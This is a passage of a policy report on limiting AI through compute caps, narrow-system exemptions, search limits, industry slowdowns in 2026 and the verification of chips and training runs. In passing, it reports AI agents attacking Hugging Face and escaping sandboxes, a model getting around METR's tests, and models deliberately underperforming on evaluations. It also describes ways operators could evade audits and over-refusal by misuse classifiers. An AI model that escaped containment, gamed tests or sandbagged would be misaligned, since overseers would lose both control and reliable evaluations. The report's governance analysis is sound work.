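Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation each year. If the amount they need falls by a factor of g every year, then after t years a training run at a cap of C operations achieves what once took

C × gᵗ.

If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, a run at a fixed cap can achieve after three years what once took 27 times as much computation. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the multiple is 216. Current estimates of the yearly factor range from 3 to 60, according to *The Closing Window*. The last column of the table shows how long it would take for a run at Scher's cap of 10²⁴ to match what a run at Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ could achieve at the start.

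| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Gain under a fixed cap after three years | Time to make up a thousandfold difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 1.7 years |

The stricter cap therefore delays a given level of ability by two to six years, if the rate holds steady and applies equally to training runs of every size. The estimates differ so much that a government couldn't know in advance how long its cap would stay effective.

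Regulators could lower the cap as methods improve. If methods became 6 times more efficient each year, regulators would have to reduce a cap of 10²⁴ operations to about 4.6 × 10²¹ after three years to keep the same level of ability out of reach. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could perform that many operations in less than four days. Regulators would then need to monitor smaller clusters too, and Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

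Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The agreement they propose would let the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately for up to 30 days. The United States and China would have to agree to keep the change longer. This would help only if regulators learned of the new method soon enough.

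### Whether caps slow the research that erodes them

A cap on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve, but it might also slow that improvement, because researchers need computation to develop and test better algorithms. Barnett (2025) investigated this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a study presented that July. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he went to the paper that introduced it and estimated the total operations in the paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of these papers would have stayed within various caps.

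Even very strict caps would have allowed about half of the innovations, whether they limited total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or limited hardware to eight H100s. The work that introduced the transformer, for instance, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight older chips.

A cap on operations and a cap on hardware would have blocked different work. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and their inventors could check them without training a whole model. One of these, ZeRO, spreads training across many chips. A cap on operations wouldn't have stopped its developers, but a cap of eight H100s would have, because they used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

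Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also found that, among innovations for which the number of operations needed could be measured, that number was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that trend continued, half of such innovations would need more than 10²⁴ operations by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research. But his estimate adds up all the experiments in a paper, whereas the agreement's cap of 10²⁴ applies to each training run, so a laboratory could stay below it by running many smaller experiments.

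The study covers only published successes, so it leaves out the computation spent on failed ideas and on later tests at larger scale. Counting those would make caps look more effective. But researchers with less computation would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett also looked only at pre-training in open models, and private laboratories may depend more on large experiments. The figure of one half is therefore rough, but a cap would have to be far stricter than Aguirre's to hold back most of the work on the list.

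That is why Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, would restrict research as well as computation. Their proposed agreement would cover research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, training a model across scattered sites, and improving how AI chips are designed and made. An international office would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or permitted under monitoring. Countries couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and each would have to penalize people who conducted it.

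Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, and hope to keep the restrictions narrow. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, which would make the rules easier to apply. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months, but warns that the restrictions would work much less well once AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett's 2025 figures support restricting research if the aim is to keep a fixed cap effective for many years, but they don't show whether the benefit would be worth the loss of scientific freedom.

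### Exempting narrow systems

A cap on all models would also restrict those that pose little of the danger the cap is meant to prevent. The agreement by Scher and colleagues would therefore allow exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Exempt projects could train models with more than 10²⁴ operations under supervision, and those using between 10²² and 10²⁴ could expect routine approval. Drug discovery, materials science and other research on specific applications would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

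Such an exemption combines the two limits by letting a developer optimize harder if it keeps the system narrow. It would also give companies a commercial reason to build the specialized services that Drexler describes.

Aguirre defines a narrow system as one designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. Under his plan, building a narrow system exempts the developer only from the strictest form of legal liability, which would make the developer pay for any harm regardless of fault. Every model, narrow or not, still has to stay below 10²⁷ operations. Aguirre leaves the detailed definition of a narrow system to groups of companies working with nonprofits and government agencies, while Scher and colleagues leave it to the agreement's technical body.

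A definition based on intended use would be easy to abuse, because a company could train a general model and call it a drug-discovery tool. Regulators could look at the training data instead. Under the agreement, developers must already submit their code and data before a monitored run, so inspectors could check that a generator was trained only on molecules and laboratory measurements. Filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a model would lack the knowledge left out of its data. But a small amount of fine-tuning can restore that knowledge, so the exemption would have to end if anyone trained the model on other material.

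A test of the data would also exclude some useful systems. Aguirre points out that driving reliably takes extensive knowledge of the real world, even though it seems like a narrow task. Michaud and colleagues found a skill that their networks learned only when trained on other problems too. For these cases, regulators could allow broad data but require that the model do no better outside its domain than a reference model trained within the cap. Developers would have to pass this test during training, because a test at the end would come too late to prevent a dangerous model. The agreement already lets inspectors request intermediate versions of a model and pause a training run that shows worrying abilities.

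An exemption for narrow systems also needs exceptions. Aguirre would apply stricter rules to an expert virology system even if it were narrow and took no actions by itself. A drug-design service might need stricter rules too, as the program that listed 40,000 toxic molecules shows.

A drug service that met all these conditions could use far more computation to search for high predicted efficacy, so its operator would still have to prevent overoptimization by stopping the search early or staying close to known molecules. If the service only returned a list, a regulator could reasonably leave that decision to the operator, since a bad result would mainly waste laboratory work. If the service could make and test its own compounds, the exemption should also limit the actions it can take.

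## What each limit costs in performance and competition

How much a limit reduces performance depends on the task. Keeping a system narrow does little harm when the job needs only one kind of skill, and limiting its search does little harm when a quick answer is nearly as good as a slow one. On hard problems, either limit can make results much worse. A company that adopts a limit alone may also lose customers to its rivals, which it would avoid if they all adopted the same limit.

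### A contest specialist and a general model

In 2024, OpenAI entered an AI system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains how the company built it. OpenAI trained its general reasoning model, o1, further on difficult programming problems, and engineers then designed a search procedure by hand. In this procedure, the system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

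The specialist scored 213 points out of 600, which put it near the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, which scored about 396, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem with o3 and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate, without using any procedure designed for the contest. During training, o3 had learned some useful checks, such as writing a slow, simple program to test the answers of a faster one.

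OpenAI also measured both systems on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests.

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, after the extra training | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, with the full search procedure | 2214 | 98 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8 |

The ratings work much like those in chess. A competitor rated D points above another should finish ahead with probability

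1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

By this formula, the complete o1-ioi system would beat o1 about 96% of the time, so specializing helped. But o3 would beat o1-ioi about 95% of the time.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more computation than o1, and the version tested on the IOI problems was also trained on more recent data. o1-ioi also wasn't narrow in its competence, since it was a general model with additional training. The comparison shows that a newer general model can quickly overtake a specialist built on an older one, so a developer who relies on specialists may have to rebuild them with each generation.

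Specialization did better in a more recent contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system that competed live in IOI 2026 and beat the highest human score. The developers first experimented with a more general model, then used what they had learned to build a model and search procedure for this one contest. Like o1-ioi, their system adapts a broadly trained language model to one task. Neither contest shows that a model trained on programming alone would do as well.

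### Where a specialist is cheaper

Specialized systems have a clearer advantage when a field has its own kind of data. AlphaFold needed far less training computation than GPT-4, and a biologist who wants a protein structure doesn't need it to write essays.

Small language models can also save money on routine steps within a larger system. A typical model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a model with one billion parameters costs roughly a seventieth as much to run as one with 70 billion. Suppose the drug-design service takes 100 steps to handle a request, and 95 of them are routine, such as copying a measurement from a report into a table. If the small model does those 95 steps and the large one does the other five, the cost falls by about 94%, assuming all the steps are equally long.

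The saving depends on the small model being very reliable. If it makes a mistake in 1% of routine steps, about 62% of requests will contain at least one mistake. At 0.1%, about 9% will. An operator therefore needs a cheap way to check the results. The service as a whole can still handle a broad range of tasks because the large model does the planning.

### Legitimate work lost to refusals

Developers of general models more often limit breadth by refusing requests in dangerous fields, and most of the people they turn away may be harmless. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests comes from someone who wants to do harm, and a classifier blocks 99% of those requests and 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would block about ten harmless requests for each harmful one.

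These losses fall mainly on people such as toxicologists and security testers, whose ordinary work resembles misuse. Anthropic reduces the loss by passing blocked requests to an older model, so the customer still gets an answer. Vetting customers also helps, although they have to complete the process first. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data did no measurable harm to general ability, but a filtered model can't supply the missing knowledge even to a toxicologist who proves her identity.

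Refusals can also affect customers outside the restricted fields. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic has held back the general release of some newer models until its misuse classifiers improve. A company that only wants help with accounting therefore has to wait too.

### What less search costs

Reducing a model's reasoning may lower its average performance across a broad set of tasks only slightly. Grok 4.7 scores 42 at low effort and 46 at high effort on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, so the lower setting keeps about 91% of the score. But this average includes tasks for which extra reasoning makes no difference.

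In the programming contests, limits reduced performance much more on hard problems. OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points, but would have averaged about 156 if OpenAI had chosen its 50 submissions at random. When the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362. The effect was similar for the 2026 project's more general model, which scored 304 at first and 502 after five rounds of correcting its own work. A rule against such corrections would have lowered its final score by 39%.

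Searching harder helps so much here because the score is very close to what the developers want. The contest's judges run each program and award points if it works. A drug service has only a prediction of efficacy, so it may gain much less from a harder search. Limiting search intensity is therefore likely to reduce performance most where a reliable check makes the limit least necessary. An operator could allow a long search for a program that must pass thorough tests and a shorter one for a molecule rated by a neural network. The operator would need to protect the tests, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol got around some of METR's.

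The formula that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling gives a rough idea of what a stricter KL limit costs. If a developer stops at a fraction f of the distance at which true quality peaks, the model keeps

2f − f²

of the possible gain. KL divergence is the square of that distance. Cutting the KL budget by 36% from its level at the peak therefore loses only 4% of the gain, but a cut of 94% loses more than half. These figures come from fairly small models, and reinforcement learning follows a different curve.

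A developer who can't measure true quality will probably overestimate how much performance is lost by limiting optimization. The proxy score usually keeps rising after true quality has peaked, so every limit appears to make the model worse. A company that reports only proxy scores could look better than a more careful rival while selling a worse product.

### Expressing a loss as time

To compare limits of different kinds, one can ask how long a company would need to make up the loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale, and its highest score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. A loss of some number of points then puts a company behind by

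12 × points lost / 15 months.

A limit that lowers a model's performance by 5 points therefore sets its developer back about four months. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda from an international meeting in Singapore, put open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. A company that gave up 5 points could therefore end up with a model close in performance to the best ones its customers can get for free.

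The calculation assumes that the frontier keeps moving at the same speed, rivals accept no limit, and the index measures what customers care about. A hospital that needs accurate summaries of patient records may not notice a 5-point loss that comes mostly from advanced mathematics. Grok's 4-point loss at low effort can't be converted this way because the Artificial Analysis index uses a different scale.

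It also matters whether a limit lowers performance by a fixed number of points or slows further progress. If a company improves by 12 points a year while its rivals improve by 15, it falls another 2.4 months behind every year and is a year behind after five years. A ban on one dangerous skill probably causes a roughly fixed loss, whereas a permanent restriction on training or on the use of AI in research could cause a growing one.

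### Why a limit costs more for one company alone

If every company gives up 5 points, customers wait four months longer for a given level of ability, but no company falls behind the others. A company that does so alone can lose customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, though both would gain from cooperating.

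In this example, which uses invented numbers, two companies with equally capable models earn 50 each. If only one company limits its model, it loses 20 of its earnings to the other. The limit costs 2 to operate. Each unlimited model causes accidents that cost each company 10 through lawsuits and lost public trust. The table shows what one company earns.

| | Rival adopts the limit | Rival doesn't |
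|---|---|---|
| Company adopts the limit | 48 | 18 |
| Company doesn't | 60 | 30 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns 12 more without the limit. But if both go without it, they earn 30 each instead of 48.

The result depends on how many customers leave. A company that adopts the limit saves 10 in accidents and spends 2, for a gain of 8. If fewer than 8 of its 50 moved to the rival, it would adopt the limit without any agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes that reputation will have this effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that, almost without fail, other companies then became much more interested in those practices. That may work for a practice that takes a few researchers' time, but it's less likely to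 persuade a rival to give up four months.

### What companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that in June the company proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI development but said all the leading laboratories would have to take part.

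But when the company did have a lead, it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later estimate that this delay probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July increased the pressure for coordination. OpenAI paused some of its training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. OpenAI researchers and some of Anthropic's senior leaders were among those who signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter asked for government support for an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. In Fortune (2026), the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler welcomed that summer's temporary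 slowdowns but called for predictable pacing across the industry instead of each company deciding for itself.

The chief executives moved closer to that position in September. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The next day, Amodei called for improving capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Altman agreed and said that the shift would have drawbacks but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

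Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its defenses, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes. OpenAI later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost," but gave no figure.

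Anthropic then postponed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that this is a substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. This wait is a breadth limit, because the finished model keeps all its abilities but may not yet do one kind of work.

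Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier company to wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days. The table converts these delays into points on Epoch's index at a rate of 15 points a year.

| Delay | Length | Equivalent loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model in capability research | 14 days | 0.6 |
| Anthropic's postponed training run | 6 weeks | 1.7 |
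| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60–90 days | 2.5–3.7 |
| Anthropic's delayed release of Mythos | About 4 months | About 5 |

The figures assume that all progress stops during a delay, so they probably overstate the loss. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Anthropic continued smaller experiments while it postponed the large run, which will recover some of the time. A company can also keep using older models in its research while a new one waits. But the table leaves out losses from moving staff. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities research.

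Investors seem to have tolerated the delay, though the evidence is weak. Anthropic had already warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose on November 30, when Amodei announced the six-week delay, but the index company MSCI added the stock to its global indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy it.

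### Who would have to coordinate

By early December, the companies' slowdowns were still voluntary. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. OpenAI wants shared safety standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. The company proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with stronger safeguards required at each threshold.

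If AI companies agreed among themselves to slow down, regulators might treat the agreement as a cartel, according to UA.News, which also reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law that applied to every company would avoid that problem, but some suppliers would still oppose it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train new models, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

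A national law also doesn't bind foreign competitors. Amodei puts American companies no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases, which equals 7.5 to 15 points on Epoch's index. A limit that set American companies back by more than that would put them behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. If he's right, a law covering only the United States could allow short delays but not enough time for the safety research he considers necessary. Amodei is more optimistic about how much safety companies can achieve in the time they have.

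### Which limits customers will pay for

Limits on which actions a system can take fit commercial incentives best. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe concerns about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adopting AI agents. A bank may therefore prefer an agent that can read invoices but can't move money, and pay more for it than for one with wider access. The developer gives up little, because it can sell the same model with different permissions to other customers.

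Competence limits appeal mainly to companies that serve one field, such as a firm that sells protein models and has no reason to pay for training on novels. A company that sells a general assistant earns money from each additional subject it covers, and customers like having one product for many jobs. Such a company is unlikely to remove a useful ability from its only model unless the law requires it or the ability creates a serious legal risk.

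Customers who pay for each token limit run-time search themselves, choosing low effort for a routine email and high effort for a difficult bug. This reduces unnecessary search, but customers stop limiting it when an answer is valuable enough, which may also be when an agent has the most to gain from breaking its limits. The provider has little reason to impose a lower ceiling, since it earns more when the model works longer. Customers will pay for restraint in training only if they can see that it makes the product better, as they might with a drug service whose molecules still work in the laboratory.

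The strongest commercial pressure against limits comes from using AI to develop better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if its models don't eventually take over improving themselves. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own beyond admitting outside evaluators. The six-week delay shows that this conclusion is slightly too strong, but a company with such a business plan can't accept long delays while its competitors continue. A 90-day wait that also applied to its competitors would hurt it far less.

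## What an outsider can verify and enforce

A cap on training computation is the easiest limit for an outsider to check, because large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity, and other companies keep records of all three. Permissions also leave records, but these are scattered among all the companies that use a model. A quantile or KL setting is harder to enforce because the owner can change that number in the program after an inspection. There is also no test that can prove a model lacks an ability.

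| Limit | What an inspector measures | Who holds the evidence | What could expose a false claim | Who could impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number and speed of chips, hours of use | Developer, cloud provider, chipmaker, power company | Records that disagree, or undeclared chips | European Commission or California's attorney general for breaking reporting duties; governments under a future cap |
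| Run-time compute | Operations per answer or per day | Developer or cloud provider | Bills or network records that show extra work | Cloud provider, by suspending the account; governments under a future cap |
| Quantile or KL setting | Code, reference distribution, sample outputs | Operator | Outputs that stray further from the reference than the setting allows | Customer, if the contract specifies the setting |
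| Missing capability | Test results, training data | Developer | One successful demonstration | Regulator or customer that relied on the claim |
| Permissions | Accounts, network rules, logs of tool use | Each deployer, plus outside services | An outside record of a forbidden action | Model provider, customer or industry regulator |

### Counting operations

Suppose that a developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer uses 40% of that capacity. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is

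10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵ operations,

which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

An inspector doesn't have to trust the 40% figure, because even at full speed these chips couldn't perform more than 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the developer reported only 10²⁴, it would be claiming it used less than 4% of a very expensive cluster, and the inspector would have good reason to request more records. A cloud provider's bills show how many chips the developer rented and for how long. The power company's meter is another check, since 10,000 of these chips draw about 10 megawatts and use about 7,200 megawatt-hours over the month. But an inspector can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone.

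Regulators don't yet make systematic use of this evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined rules in the EU, the United States and the UK, and found no independent technical way to check the figures developers report. Software has recognized AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity with about 95% accuracy, but only in tests where nobody tried to fool it. A developer could also split a training run among several cloud providers. In theory, the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could have looked like 58 unrelated jobs of 10²² operations each, and the providers would have noticed only by comparing their records.

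### Finding the chips

Counting operations only works for chips the inspector knows about. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Further research could probably identify the owners of many others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is, and the data centers Epoch has identified hold only about 15% of the chips.

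Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. One image classifier recognized every facility above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one. The table combines these findings with how long clusters of different sizes, again running at 40% of capacity, would take to reach the caps proposed by Scher and colleagues (10²⁴ operations) and Aguirre (10²⁷).

| H100 chips | How visible the site is | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
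|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container, with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually visible by satellite if nobody hides it | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

A cheater could break the stricter cap in a month with 1,000 chips in an ordinary building. Breaking Aguirre's cap within a year would take about 80,000 chips, which are much harder to conceal. A lower cap is therefore harder to verify, though it may prevent more dangerous models.

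New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these processors need. Governments could require a *chip registry*, a record of each chip's identity, owner and location from the time it leaves the factory until it is destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registries as a near-term measure that needs engineering work but no new research.

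Someone still has to check that the registry is accurate. Inspectors can visit a data center today and compare serial numbers, but a determined owner may deceive them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines already smuggled to China. The paper advises inspectors to check that the equipment runs.

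Another proposal is to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner had secretly moved 5% of a large stock abroad, a request for 60 random chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. Inspectors wouldn't need to travel, and data centers already remove and replace chips that fail. But nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a counterfeit.

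### What a chip can prove about itself

*Hardware attestation* lets a chip prove facts about itself. An advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key, which it can use to sign a reply to a challenge without revealing the key. If a trusted server at a known location receives the signed reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the challenge, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

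Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method only works once a chip is running and connected, so it can't detect a diversion during shipping. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, and someone who takes over a trusted server can falsify the measurements.

Verifying what a chip has computed is harder than verifying where it is. The H100 already counts its operations, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults, and an owner might tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into wide use. When the paper appeared in April 2026, Nvidia's system for attesting to a computation also didn't work across many chips,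 and large models train on thousands at once. For now, attestation can help an inspector locate chips but can't certify the size of a training run.

Even tracking is at an early stage. In late November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialized cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count. According to the same article, Nvidia hasn't announced penalties for customers who refuse. Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

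Congress may make chip tracking compulsory. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It wouldn't give anyone the ability to switch off a diverted chip, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out. Another bill, described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information.

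In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can already impose civil penalties on people who smuggle chips to forbidden places or customers, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. But a company that owns its chips legally could train a model of any size without breaking the rules against smuggling, so a compute cap would need its own penalties.

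### How restraint could become harder

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: algorithmic progress, new methods that need less training computation, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI systems that can run without human help. He rates six others as difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places that governments can't track.

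A government that expected a ban might obstruct enforcement by stockpiling chips beforehand or refusing to let foreign inspectors into military data centers. Developers could also learn to train one model across many small sites. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognize.

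Barnett also explains why governments can't wait for a dangerous model and then order its deletion. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training normally creates many copies on different machines. A developer that had deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a rival country, so governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run the model.

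He is more hopeful about political obstacles, because a country that refuses inspections can change its mind. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite distrusting each other.

Barnett's ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and he acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. He concludes that governments should act early. Someone who doubts the danger could reply that this uncertainty makes intrusive rules hard to justify. That objection is weaker against a chip registry, since the United States could use one to enforce its existing export controls even if it never capped training.

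### Checking computation at run time

A provider that charges by the token already records token counts, which are much of the evidence about run-time computation. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to write a million tokens. An inspector who knows the model's size and the number of tokens can therefore estimate the computation used to produce an answer.

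It is hard to ensure that the records are complete. An operator could generate 1,000 answers, then record and return only the one with the highest score. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from all the traffic between a computing cluster and the outside world. An inspector could rerun some of the recorded requests to check that the declared model produced the recorded answers. But rejected answers might never leave the cluster, so the inspector would also have to find out what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

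This kind of monitoring suits large data centers, but an operator with its own copy of a model can run that copy on a few chips in an office, where inspectors would not think to look.

### Settings that an operator can change

The drug-design service might promise to choose molecules at random from the top 1% of its reference distribution. An auditor can read the program and confirm that it sets q to 0.01, but the operator can change q to 0.0001 after the audit. The auditor also has to check the reference distribution, because the top 1% of an already heavily optimized set may be far from anything chemists would propose.

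An auditor can get some independent evidence from sample outputs. With q = 0.1, no molecule should appear more than ten times as often as it does in the reference distribution. If a molecule makes up 1 in 1,000 reference designs but appears 50 times in 1,000 outputs, the operator almost certainly isn't using the promised setting. This test works only when outputs repeat. A language model rarely writes the same paragraph twice, so the auditor would need access to the probabilities inside the program.

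An auditor with copies of the original and trained models can check a KL limit more directly, by estimating the divergence from a large sample of the trained model's answers. An estimate of 12 nats would be strong evidence against a promise to stay within 10. But the sample will probably miss an extreme answer that the model gives once in 100,000 tries, and a model can exploit a heavy-tailed error through such rare answers. The auditor also has to know that customers receive the same trained model.

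An operator can get around the approved setting without changing it. Suppose the service runs its quantilizer 100 times with q = 0.01 and returns the highest-scoring result. On average, the returned molecule comes from about the top 0.01% of the reference distribution. A harmful option can then be up to 10,000 times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, rather than up to 100 times. Every run follows the rule, but the extra selection happens outside the program the auditor approved. Similarly, returning the best of 1,000 answers from a KL-limited model can move the output distribution up to about 6 nats away from the approved model.

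Better hardware would solve part of this problem by letting a chip attest that it ran the approved code. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that outsiders can't yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data. Even if they could, someone would still have to count how often the code ran. A provider that hosts the program can count and limit each account's runs, so a cap on run-time computation could help enforce a limit on selection. If an operator runs its own copy, an outsider has little chance of noticing any cheating.

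### Proving that an ability is missing

One successful test shows that a model has an ability, but many failures don't show that it lacks the ability. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a task, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1% with those prompts and tools, but it might succeed half the time with a better prompt. A model may also hold back. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which models deliberately performed below their ability.

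Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a model can do after training it, instead of specifying its abilities in advance. They can't certify a model once and rely on the result indefinitely, as they might with an aircraft part. Fine-tuning or new tools can change what the model can do, and a supplier may update it without warning the companies that rent it. Each change can make earlier tests unreliable.

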